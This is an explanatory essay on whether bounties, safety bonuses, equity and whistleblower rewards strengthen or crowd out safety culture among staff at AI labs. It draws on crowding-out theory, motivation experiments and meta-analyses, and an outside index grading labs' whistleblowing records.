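# Do financial incentives strengthen or crowd out safety culture inside AI labs?

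## Safety culture, the four incentives, and what crowding out means

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff test models for danger, research how to make them behave as intended, build safeguards and advise on whether to release a model. Four kinds of payment could affect this work: bounties for finding flaws, bonuses that depend on safety, shares in the company, and rewards for reporting wrongdoing. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have argued over whether paying people for something they already want to do weakens their wish to do it. Economists call such a weakening crowding out. Almost none of the controlled evidence on it comes from AI labs, so conclusions about them depend heavily on how well findings from other workplaces apply.

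### The origin of safety culture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the review that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident, but did not define it. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues overriding priority and "the attention warranted by their significance". It thought good procedures were not enough if staff followed them mechanically. Staff also had to ask what could go wrong before starting a task, and to stop and think when a problem arose.

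The group did not object to money as such. It expected managers to praise people for commendable attitudes to safety and to try to give them some tangible reward. It warned plant operators against basing incentives on output alone and against punishing errors in a way that taught people to hide them. All of this was expert opinion about good practice, and the group did not compare plants that gave such rewards with plants that did not.

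In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) divided safety culture into four parts. He argued that where accidents are rare, an organisation can stay wary only by collecting information about errors and near-misses from the people closest to the hazard. This requires a reporting culture, in which people are ready to disclose their own mistakes. Reporting depends on a just culture, in which people trust that they will be encouraged or even rewarded for providing safety information, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is clear. The other two parts are a flexible culture, in which experts on the spot take charge during an emergency, and a learning culture, in which managers act on what they find out.

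What gets people to report? Reason drew five factors from two successful aviation schemes, one run by NASA and one by British Airways:

- protection from discipline, as far as practicable
- confidentiality
- a separation between those who collect reports and those who punish
- quick and useful feedback
- an easy form

Reason's list does not include payment. The NASA scheme did offer something of value, since a pilot who reported an inadvertent violation within ten days could usually escape a fine or a suspended licence, and it received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. But Reason had picked schemes that worked and had no paid scheme to compare them with, so we can't conclude from his list that payment is useless or harmful. More reports also don't always mean fewer accidents. In a Swedish study he cites, a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from the workforce but no significant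 fall in the accident rate.

### What it asks of people at an AI developer

At an AI developer, safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine whether people raise, listen to and act on safety concerns when doing so hurts them or the company. For example, an evaluator admits that the test she used to clear a model last month was flawed, a researcher questions a release that his colleagues have spent weeks preparing, or a team lead asks for a delay just after a competitor has launched. Each of them faces embarrassment or loses goodwill or standing, and the company may lose revenue.

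An employer would struggle to write any of them into a contract, because nobody can list unnoticed flaws in advance. Checking afterwards is hardly easier, because a delay that prevents a disaster looks much like one that was never needed. Reason similarly separates successful actions from correct ones. A reckless act can still achieve its aim, and a release that goes well may have been a bad decision. Paying staff for each concern they raise will bring in many trivial ones, while paying them for a quarter without reported problems will lead them to keep problems to themselves.

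Employers therefore rely on intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something because it is interesting or because one thinks it is right. Looking for a model's weaknesses may be absorbing work, but few people enjoy delaying a colleague's launch, so their sense of what is right probably matters more there. If payment damaged that sense, employers would have little to replace it with.

### The four incentives

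**Bug bounties** are payments a developer makes to outsiders, usually independent security researchers, for reporting flaws in its systems. They tend to rise with the severity of the flaw, from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. OpenAI's programme opened in 2023 with a range of $200 to $20,000. Bounties originally covered ordinary software faults, but some developers now also pay for reports of ways around a model's safeguards.

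A **safety bonus** is money a company pays its own executives or employees when a safety metric, such as an injury rate or an audit score, reaches a target. In the heavy industries where these bonuses are common, the safety metric usually determines less than half of the annual bonus, so the safety portion grows with salary.

**Equity.** Developers pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages, typically over about four years. The value of equity depends on the value of the company, so there is no usual amount, and at a fast-growing developer it can far exceed salary. Equity is not a payment for safety, but it is included here because it gives safety staff a stake in the commercial success of the models they judge.

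**Whistleblower rewards** are government payments to people whose reports of wrongdoing lead to a sanction, usually a share of the penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. An award can reach millions of dollars, but it is paid only if the case succeeds, often years after the report. This delay may weaken the incentive. According to Reason's summary of workplace psychology, rewards change behaviour most when they come soon after the act, and the effect of delayed rewards is doubtful.

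Any of these would come on top of high pay. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported that OpenAI's job listing offered $555,000 a year plus equity for an executive to reduce harms from its models. This is one senior post, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary evaluator earns, but a $20,000 bounty would be less than 4 per cent of that salary. A bounty is also a contingent reward, which a person receives only for doing a specified task, whereas the head of preparedness earns the same salary whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous.

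### Five ways money can act

Suppose a developer offers its safety staff $5,000 for every serious flaw they find in the company's own tests. Reporting flaws now pays more, so staff report more of them. This is the price effect, which ordinary economics predicts.

Crowding out works against this effect. An evaluator who used to report flaws because that was the point of her job may come to see reporting as a paid extra, and her intrinsic motivation falls. Crowding out is hard to spot because both effects can operate at once, so the number of reports may rise even as the motive behind them weakens. The loss would show if the company withdrew the payment and reports dropped below their starting level, or if staff grew less willing to do related unpaid things, such as asking for a delay. But staff who take the $5,000 as a sign that the company values candour may care more than before, which economists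 call crowding in. Formal models of the subject are largely about what recipients infer from a payment.

Financial incentives also change who works at a lab. In this selection effect, the offer attracts some applicants and puts off others, so next year's team may care more about money, or be more talented, even though no individual's motives have changed.

In a conflict of interest, by contrast, a person stands to lose money by giving an honest judgement. For example, a safety researcher whose shares would gain from a launch has a financial reason not to oppose it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts, which may deter them from disclosing what they know. According to The Information, OpenAI also once required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements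 to keep equity that had already vested. The policy caused an outcry in May 2024, and the company has since removed it. Employees who keep quiet under such terms may still care about safety as much as before.

The last mechanism is that incentives distort what the company measures. Economists treat this as a multitask problem, in which paying for the countable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. If a company pays $5,000 for each flaw found in a test, staff have reason to look for many flaws that can be counted separately and to neglect the slower work of asking whether the test measures the right thing.

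Strictly, only the fall in intrinsic motivation is crowding out. People who complain that money corrupts safety work often also mean selection, conflict of interest and distortion, and the remedies for these problems have little in common. A developer can ease a conflict of interest by changing the vesting terms or by taking release decisions away from people with a large stake. It can reduce distortion by dropping a bad measure. None of these changes would restore a motive that payment had weakened. OpenAI's former equity rule is good evidence that money can buy silence, but it isn't evidence on whether bonuses make people care less.

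### How outsiders judge safety culture at AI developers

The most systematic public attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain.

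The governance and accountability domain comes closest to assessing safety culture, particularly through its indicator on reporting culture and whistleblowing track record. For that indicator, the institute's staff looked at known whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' treatment of dissent, leaks, and departures over safety. Under their benchmark, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The evidence listed for the nine companies consists mainly of dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and contract clauses, and includes no such survey for any of them.

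Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus; xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral failed. Each grade covers legal structure and written policy as well as safety culture. The gap between policy and conduct is more informative. The institute gave similar scores to the whistleblowing policies of Anthropic (5.7 out of 10), Google (5.6), OpenAI (5.4) and Meta (4.7), but reviewers found the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with their policies. They were hardest on Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former policy director, who faces $50,000 for each breach. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work.

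The Future of Life Institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but a company could have that record either because it treats critics well or because nobody dares to speak. The institute acknowledges that relying on documented practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture. Of the four incentives, its index covers only bug bounties, not bonuses, equity or whistleblower rewards, so it cannot show whether pay and safety culture are correlated.

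Interviews give more direct evidence of what staff think. The campaign appeal *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on conversations with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. These accounts fit Reason's emphasis on trust, but the interviews supported a campaign for stronger policies, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk.

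There is almost no evidence on why people do safety work. In June 2026 Qureshi recorded an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who had held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier developers. Sun heard a mixture of motives: optimism about what AI could do for humanity, a belief that the technology was coming anyway, and a wish to secure one's own future before automation created a "permanent underclass". The last is plainly financial. But Sun gave no count of how many held each view, and she was describing AI researchers in general, so safety staff may well differ. She also thought status influences whether young people choose safety work or other work, which would be a selection effect that doesn't involve money. Her reason was that "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley, though technical safety research seemed less affected.

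Nobody seems to have published a survey of safety staff's motives, let alone one that followed the same people before and after their pay changed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has designed a survey of people inside AI companies. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate a concern, and the channels for disclosing it.

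## What theory predicts when people are paid for safety

In the early 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling worked in the Executive Office of the US President, where staff willingly came in on Saturdays because they felt that they and their work were important. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Schelling recalled, Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of the subject, opens with this story. The story relies on Schelling's memory, and the meetings may have stopped only because the office now had to pay for them. But if the staff did lose their enthusiasm, economists have to explain how an extra reward could make people do less.

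In standard economic models, payment can't crowd out conscience, because the two are treated as separate motives whose effects add up. A bonus therefore has the same effect on someone who cares about the work as on someone who doesn't. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption. Theories of crowding out all reject this assumption, but they differ on how a payment affects a person's motives, and therefore on when it is harmless.

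### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose a safety researcher's effort is e = v − k + p, where v is her intrinsic motivation, p is the bonus, and k is the motivation she loses once the company offers any bonus. Let v be 10 and k be 4. Without a bonus her effort is 10. A bonus of 2 lowers it to 8, a bonus of 4 brings it back to 10, and a bonus of 6 raises it to 12. If the company then withdraws the bonus and the loss persists, her effort is 6.

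The loss could also grow with the bonus. The table compares the fixed loss with two growing ones.

| Bonus | No loss | Fixed loss of 4 | Loss of half the bonus | Loss of 1.5 times the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Withdrawn after 6, loss persists | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The right policy depends on which column is correct. If her loss is fixed, the company should pay either more than 4 or nothing. If her loss is half of each bonus, every bonus raises her effort, though by less than the company expects. If her loss is larger than the bonus, no bonus is worth paying.

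With the fixed loss, a bonus of 6 brings effort to 12, which looks like a success, but effort would have been 16 without the loss. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think researchers often overlook such losses because many experiments don't estimate what people would have done if their motives had stayed the same. They found signs of both a fixed and a growing loss in a German laboratory game that did include such an estimate.

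In their model, the loss is also proportional to the motivation a person starts with. Suppose three researchers have motivations of 10, 5 and 0, and a bonus removes 40 per cent of each person's motivation but adds 3 units of effort. Their efforts become 9, 6 and 3. Average effort rises from 5 to 6, but the most committed researcher does less. An AI developer that looked only at the average would miss this decline among the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

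With crowding in, k is negative and effort rises by more than the bonus alone would explain. Bowles later wrote a book about such cases, *The Moral Economy*. According to *The Devil is in the Details* (Kranton, 2017), he argues that policymakers who take these interactions into account can make incentives and social motives reinforce each other.

If the bonus only changed how the researcher saw her situation, her effort should return to 10 when the company removes it. The loss would last only if her values had changed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe Hwang and Bowles's model of how such a change could spread through a group. People tend to adopt the values they believe are common around them. When a company pays for reports of flaws, a newcomer can't tell whether her colleagues report out of concern or for the money, so she underestimates how many of them care and is less likely to start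 caring herself. The payment also reduces what people sacrifice by acting conscientiously, which works in the opposite direction. The harmful effect disappears if newcomers don't imitate their colleagues, or if they judge their colleagues' motives correctly.

This mechanism comes closest to a decline in safety culture because it changes what people expect of each other. The change would take years to appear, and an employer who measured only the motivation of existing staff would miss it. If newcomers to teams with paid reporting judged their colleagues' motives as accurately as newcomers to other teams did, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

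### Rewards as control or as information

The best-known psychological explanation of why a bonus would reduce motivation is cognitive evaluation theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s. They start from the idea that people enjoy activities that make them feel competent and in charge of what they do. A reward can affect both feelings. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, quote Deci's view that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one.

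If the controlling aspect of a reward is stronger, the person comes to see the reward as her reason for doing the task, feels less free, and loses interest. If the informational aspect is stronger, she learns that she is good at the task and becomes more interested. A $5,000 bonus could therefore have either effect. An evaluator who must find five flaws by Friday to earn it will probably feel controlled. One who receives it unexpectedly, with an explanation of why her discovery mattered, learns something about her own ability.

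Close supervision and arbitrary deadlines can also feel controlling, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that their effects are very similar to those of financial rewards. A developer that replaced its safety bonus with closer monitoring of staff might therefore gain nothing.

It's less clear how far the theory applies to conscience. Deci and Ryan were mainly explaining why people lose interest in things they enjoy, such as puzzles. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment in which toddlers helped an adult less often after receiving toys for helping, so the effect may extend to acts of kindness, though fetching a dropped object is very different from risking one's standing at work.

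The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say afterwards that a harmful reward felt controlling and a harmless one felt informative. To test it fairly, researchers would have to ask people how controlling a reward feels before measuring their motivation. If people who felt controlled kept doing the task unpaid as often as people who had never received a reward, the theory would be wrong.

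### A bonus as bad news

Bénabou and Tirole accept that rewards can do harm, but they don't assume that people dislike rewards. In their 2003 model, the harm comes from what a worker infers about the person offering the bonus.

Suppose running a test is worth 10 to an evaluator and she expects the effort to be a burden of 8, so she is willing to run it. Her manager knows the test is gruelling, worries that she has heard this too and will refuse, and offers her a bonus of 2. The evaluator infers from the offer that the test is harder than she thought, and raises her estimate of the burden to 11. She still runs the test, because the test and the bonus are together worth 12 to her. But if the manager asks her again without a bonus, she will refuse, because the test alone is worth only 10.

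A bonus can convey bad news about the worker as well as the task. If a manager offers an evaluator a bonus because she doubts the evaluator's ability, the evaluator may come to doubt it too. An employer can avoid this by paying a higher fixed salary and a smaller bonus, which signals confidence that the evaluator will succeed.

A bonus in this model raises effort while it lasts, unlike a small bonus in the fixed-loss example. It does damage later, when the employer withdraws it or asks for similar work without it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this is why workers who receive a reward once come to expect it every time.

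A bonus signals bad news to a worker only if the employer knows something relevant that she doesn't and is more inclined to offer a bonus when that information is bad. If employers offer bonuses mainly when the news is good, the effect reverses. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who leaves a fixed-salary job to lead a new division with performance pay, and who takes the new contract as a sign of trust. A reward that the employer didn't promise in advance can also raise motivation, because the worker learns that the employer valued what she did enough to reward it without being obliged to.

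At an AI developer, evaluators probably know more than executives about how tedious or difficult their tests are, so evaluators would learn little from being offered a bonus for running them. But executives know more about how the company makes release decisions. If they offered a bonus for raising objections, staff might suspect that objections were usually futile and that the company was paying them to object as a formality.

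The model also gives a reason to distrust simple comparisons between companies, because employers offer the largest bonuses where they expect the least enthusiasm. Bonuses and low motivation will therefore occur together even if the bonuses work. A company could avoid this problem by setting the size of each bonus at random and telling staff it had done so, since they could then infer nothing about the task or themselves from a large bonus. If staff still lost interest, that would be evidence against Bénabou and Tirole's explanation, but not against Deci and Ryan's, because a randomly chosen bonus can still feel controlling.

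### Pay and the credit for doing right

People who raise safety concerns may also want others to see that they care. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole model people who differ in how much they care about a cause and about money, and who want to appear caring and not greedy. Observers see what a person does and what she receives for it, but not why.

Observers credit an unpaid good act to concern for the cause, but once somebody pays for it, they also have to consider greed as a motive. If concern and greed are unrelated in the population and vary equally, observers attribute 1/(1 + y²) of an unusually large contribution to concern, where y is the rate of pay. That share falls from all of it at a rate of 0 to half at 1, a fifth at 2, and a tenth at 3.

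Losing credit for a good act offsets the attraction of being paid for it. If people care enough about their reputation, raising the payment within a certain range leads to fewer good acts. Above that range, they have little credit left to lose, so higher pay leads to more good acts, as it usually does. Secret payments may not solve the problem, because people also judge themselves. Someone who no longer remembers exactly why she reported a flaw may recall the payment and wonder whether she did it for the money.

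The most dangerous payment rate may be well above zero. An act is still a sacrifice if the payment is worth less than the time it takes. Once the payment exceeds the value of that time, the act becomes profitable and starts to look like greed, and Bénabou and Tirole show that good acts can drop sharply at this point. An hour may be worth almost nothing to a student in a laboratory experiment, but the two weeks an engineer spends documenting a flaw could be worth thousands of dollars.

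How common an act is also affects whether reputation weakens or strengthens the effect of paying for it. People who perform rare, heroic acts gain honour, which a payment dilutes by attracting imitators. When nearly everyone performs an act, the few who refuse suffer stigma. A payment that persuades some of them to take part makes the rest look even worse, so social pressure adds to the effect of the money, which is a form of crowding in. This suggests that paying people to report flaws would do less harm at a company where almost everyone already reports them.

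Stigma also requires observers to know that a person had the chance to act. Inaction reveals little when there are plausible excuses for it. In safety testing, colleagues often can't tell whether an evaluator who stayed silent hid a problem or never noticed it. If a company recorded who had reviewed what, colleagues could more easily see who had stayed silent, but staff might feel monitored.

An employer could use praise instead of money up to a point. Publicity makes good acts more attractive to people who care about their image, but it also leads observers to suspect that image was the motive. In the model, once an act is very public, the benefit of publicity grows only with the cube root of the act's visibility, so an employer would need eight times as much publicity to double that benefit.

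The argument depends on observers, such as colleagues, giving less credit to a paid reporter than to an unpaid one who did the same thing.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

The multitask problem can arise without any change in people's motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom model it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) for an employee who likes her work enough to do some of it without any incentive.

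An evaluator might be happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Her manager asks her to spend half her time looking for flaws in a model and half checking whether the company's tests measure the right things. She doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she agrees. The manager can count the flaws but can't judge the checking. If the company adds a payment for each flaw she finds, even a small one gives her a reason to spend all her time on flaws. If the results are worthless without the checking, the company has paid her more for worthless results. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

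This extreme result assumes that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, so that the employee can move her time freely between them. For other cases they derive a more general formula. If one ignores the risk that the employee bears, it reduces to

bonus rate = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours she takes from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If she takes half an hour from the checking for each extra hour spent on flaws, the best bonus rate is 0. If she takes three-quarters of an hour, it is −0.5, which means that the company would do better to discourage her from looking for more flaws.

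The sign of d changes if the tasks help each other. If looking for flaws teaches her where the tests are weak, and each extra hour of it leads her to spend another half hour on checking, then d is −0.5 and the best rate rises to 2. Before offering a bonus, a developer would need to know whether the two kinds of work compete or support each other, which could easily differ between teams.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives to incentive pay for every task. An employer can split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. It can also protect an unmeasured task by weakening the incentives for the tasks that compete with it.

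IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* broadly favours such incentives, but notes that when some American blood drives offered rewards, part of the increase in donations came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive. It also describes Red Cross drives that give small rewards to everyone who turns up, whether or not they donate, so that nobody has a reason to lie about their health. An AI developer could likewise pay evaluators for their time rather than for what they find.

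A workplace would refute the multitask theory if two tasks competed for the same hours, the employer paid for only one, and the other did not suffer. Someone outside the bonus scheme would have to assess the unmeasured work, because the company's own figures would show only the work that improved.

### Matching people to a mission

The discussion so far has assumed that payment doesn't change who works at an organisation. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005) examines how workers and employers find each other. When workers share their employer's mission, such as teaching children or relieving poverty, the organisation becomes more efficient and has less need of strong incentives.

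A simplified calculation shows why. Let a worker's effort equal her bonus plus the value she places on the mission, and let each unit of effort bring the employer 20 before it pays the bonus. An employer that maximises what it keeps will choose these bonuses:

| Value the worker places on the mission | Best bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

The fully committed worker receives no bonus and works twice as hard as the indifferent one. The employer doesn't need to offer her a bonus, but a bonus would not reduce her motivation, so this is not crowding out. Low bonuses at charities or safety teams are therefore not evidence that bonuses do harm.

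The advantage disappears if the organisation changes its mission. Suppose a company recruits researchers who place a value of 20 on its commitment to safety, and they later decide that it has become an ordinary business. The value they place on that commitment falls to 0, and their effort would also fall to 0 without a bonus. The company responds with a bonus of 10, which raises their effort to 10. An outsider would see bonuses rise and commitment collapse at about the same time, and could easily blame the bonuses for the collapse.

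Pay may also affect who applies. Bénabou and Tirole mention the argument that armies should pay soldiers relatively little, to attract patriots instead of mercenaries. AI developers that did this could lose many able researchers who sincerely care about safety but also have mortgages and other offers. Yet hiring the wrong people can also do harm. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model teams of two that produce nothing unless both members make an effort. If a safety review works like this, one careless reviewer can waste the work of a dedicated one.

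Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts that workers who share an employer's mission need smaller bonuses than other workers to do the same work.

### Predictions for the four incentives

Safety bonuses have the worst prospects. Employers announce them in advance and tie them to a target, so staff are likely to feel controlled. They cover only what the company can measure. Staff may also take a bonus as bad news about the company's priorities, which executives may know more about. Together, the theories predict that the measured indicator will improve while unpaid candour declines and stays low for some time after the bonus ends. Part of the improvement may be false if staff hide incidents. An unannounced award for good judgement should do much less harm, at least until staff learn to expect it. The prediction that candour will decline would be wrong if a company introduced an ordinary safety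 bonus and its staff kept questioning releases as often as before.

Theory supports **bug bounties** better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning favours strong incentives for outside researchers, because they have no other duties at the company to neglect and the company can check the flaws they report. Outsiders also choose their own targets and hours, so they have less reason to feel controlled. Bounties should therefore bring in more reports, mainly of the kinds of flaw that qualify for payment. The main risk is that they may discourage people who used to report flaws as a public service, if the payment makes them look mercenary and is too small to compensate for that. A fall in total reports after a company introduced bounties would suggest that this group is important. These arguments don't support paying the company's own evaluators per flaw, because evaluators have other duties they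 could neglect.

Theories of incentives suggest conflicting effects for **whistleblower rewards**. Few people report their employer to the government, so those who do can earn honour, but a reward casts doubt on their motives. Turning the money down may not restore their reputation. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, refusing a reward can look like vanity, so people may accept one they would rather refuse. But the awards are so large that the financial incentive should outweigh the loss of reputation. The government is also unlikely to know more about an employee's job than she does, so she can't learn much about it from the offer, though she may take it as a sign that society wants such reports. Overall, rewards should lead to more reports, but also to more suspicion of the people who make them.

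**Equity** should cause little crowding out in the strict sense, because staff receive it whether or not they raise a concern, so it doesn't turn any particular safety act into a paid one. The danger is a conflict of interest. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, raising the company's value competes with judging releases, and their remedy would be to reduce the stake of anyone who judges releases. The multitask theory predicts that staff with larger holdings will object to fewer releases even if they are equally worried, and that they will object more once they have sold. If they stayed silent after selling because they no longer cared, that would look more like crowding out. Comparing large and small shareholders couldn't settle this, because people who worry most about safety may choose to hold less equity. Researchers would need cases in which stakes changed for reasons unrelated to employees'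 views, such as a sudden rise in the company's valuation.

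## Experiments and meta-analyses on whether pay weakens motivation

Output can rise while motivation falls, so psychologists test for crowding out by watching what people do after payment stops, when they are free to do something else.

### Deci's puzzle experiment

Edward Deci devised this test for his doctoral research and published it in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the work in detail. Richard Ryan is Deci's long-standing collaborator and so a party to the dispute that followed, but the account discusses the flaws openly and acknowledges that a leading journal would probably reject the 1971 paper today.

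Deci asked 24 students to solve puzzles by assembling blocks into shapes shown in drawings, in three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Deci used this time to measure intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, because the students thought they were alone and had nothing to gain by continuing.

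Deci paid neither group in the first session. In the second, he paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved, and the other worked unpaid. In the third, he told the paid group that the budget had run out. During the break, these students spent much less time on the puzzles than they had in the first session. The unpaid group's time fell by less.

The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily have been due to chance. Even if it was real, the students may have been annoyed at losing their pay, or tired of puzzles after rushing through them for money. Some may also have still felt that they ought to perform, because the break came in the middle of the session.

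Deci also tested the idea at a college newspaper, where he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and left another team of four unpaid. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved and was absent somewhat more often. Because there was only one paid team and one unpaid team, any other difference between them could explain the result, and speed is a poor measure of interest.

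In a third experiment, Deci praised students for their puzzle-solving instead of paying them. Their interest held up over the sessions, while an unpraised group's interest declined.

In simpler follow-up experiments in 1972, he randomly assigned people to different rewards and measured their free-time activity straight after a single session. Payment for solving puzzles again reduced that activity, but payment just for turning up did not. At an AI developer, a fixed salary resembles the payment for turning up, while a bonus for each flaw found resembles the dollar per puzzle. High salaries alone therefore give little reason to expect crowding out.

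Other psychologists found similar effects with different tasks. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some schoolchildren a "good player award" for drawing, and days later these children spent less of their free time drawing than children who got no award. In the experiment with toddlers mentioned earlier, thanking the children instead of giving them a toy did not make them help less later.

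In a Japanese experiment from 2010, which Ryan and colleagues also describe, participants played a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Half of them knew they would earn money for each success, and the other half received a comparable sum as a surprise afterwards. Those who had expected the money played less in their free time. Money alone can't explain the difference, because both groups received it but only one knew beforehand that success would earn it.

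### How two teams read the same experiments

By the early 1990s psychologists had run about a hundred such experiments. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results statistically in a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that rewards did little harm to motivation and that teachers could easily avoid it. Robert Eisenberger and Cameron made the same case in 1996 and suggested that the harm was largely a myth.

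Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covered 128 studies. They reported the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations, which makes studies with different tasks comparable.

| Reward | Effect on free-time activity | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
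| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.40 means the average person rewarded for working on a task later spent less free time on it than about 66 per cent of unrewarded people did. The effect is moderate, and many rewarded people would still have spent more time on the task than many unrewarded people.

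Two teams drew opposite conclusions from largely the same experiments, in large part because they averaged different things. Cameron and Pierce gave weight to overall averages across types of reward, whereas Deci's team treated each type separately. If, for example, half of the studies use praise, with an effect of +0.33, and half use payment for working on the task, with an effect of −0.40, the overall average is about −0.04, which looks as if rewards make no difference.

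Including dull tasks had a similar effect on the average. A person who finds a task boring has no interest to lose, and a reward may even increase her interest. If three experiments with interesting tasks each find an effect of −0.40 and one with a dull task finds +0.40, the average is only −0.20. Cameron and Pierce mixed the two kinds of task, while Deci's team concentrated on interesting ones because their theory predicts harm only there. Deci's team also found wrong figures and misclassified studies in the earlier analysis, and Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) still called it seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*.

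Averaging the effects of rewards across dull and interesting tasks makes sense for a manager who wants to know how rewards affect a whole job, but the average is a poor guide to either kind of task. Safety staff may spend a morning reading thousands of nearly identical model outputs and an afternoon inventing a new attack. Paying for the first task is unlikely to reduce their enjoyment of it, but paying for the second might.

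Opponents of the 1999 analysis published another one in 2001, which separated dull tasks from interesting ones, although Ryan and colleagues write that nobody seriously challenged the earlier analysis. By then the two sides agreed on a good deal. Both found that praise helps, and that a material reward can reduce interest in an enjoyable task if people expect it and receive it largely regardless of how well they do.

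The two sides still disagreed about rewards for doing a task well. Deci's team put the effect at −0.28, while their opponents found either no harm or a gain. This case matters most for safety bonuses, because companies usually pay them for reaching a target. Part of the difficulty is that such a reward also tells people they did well. Its effect will look worse if the comparison group got the same feedback without the money, and better if that group got no feedback.

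Deci's opponents also claimed that rewards could make people feel more self-determined. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, his 1999 reply with Ryan and Koestner, Deci objected that they had confused control over an outcome with the source of an action. An evaluator whose bonus depends only on her own work has complete control over whether she earns it, but she may still feel that she is doing the work for the bonus, which a survey question about control would not detect.

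Rewards also reduced people's free-time activity on a task more than their stated interest in it. For payments tied to working on the task, the effect on stated interest was less than half as large. A staff survey might therefore miss a real loss of interest. But the gap could also mean that free-time activity partly measures something else, such as irritation that the money has stopped.

The experiments were also small, which is another reason for caution. A later survey of 82 papers on related questions, by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, found a median of 15 people per condition. With groups that small, the observed effect has to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant, nearly twice the largest effect in the table. If the true effect were −0.40, only about one experiment in five would detect it. If journals prefer significant results, the published experiments would exaggerate the harm.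 The later reviews reduced this problem by including unpublished dissertations, but they can't have found every abandoned study.

### Performance is a different question

Employers usually care about results, and many later meta-analyses examine performance instead of interest. The best known of these in psychology, by Weibel, Rost and Osterloh (2010), found that financial incentives reduce performance on interesting tasks. Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022) examined almost the same question in a newer set of studies, mostly laboratory experiments, and found that incentives improve performance on such tasks.

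Even if these studies had agreed, they wouldn't have settled whether pay weakens motivation. As the earlier table of bonuses shows, a small bonus with no loss of motivation can produce the same effort as a larger bonus with some loss. A finding that pay has no effect on performance is also ambiguous, since the bonus may have offset a loss of motivation or been too small for anyone to care about.

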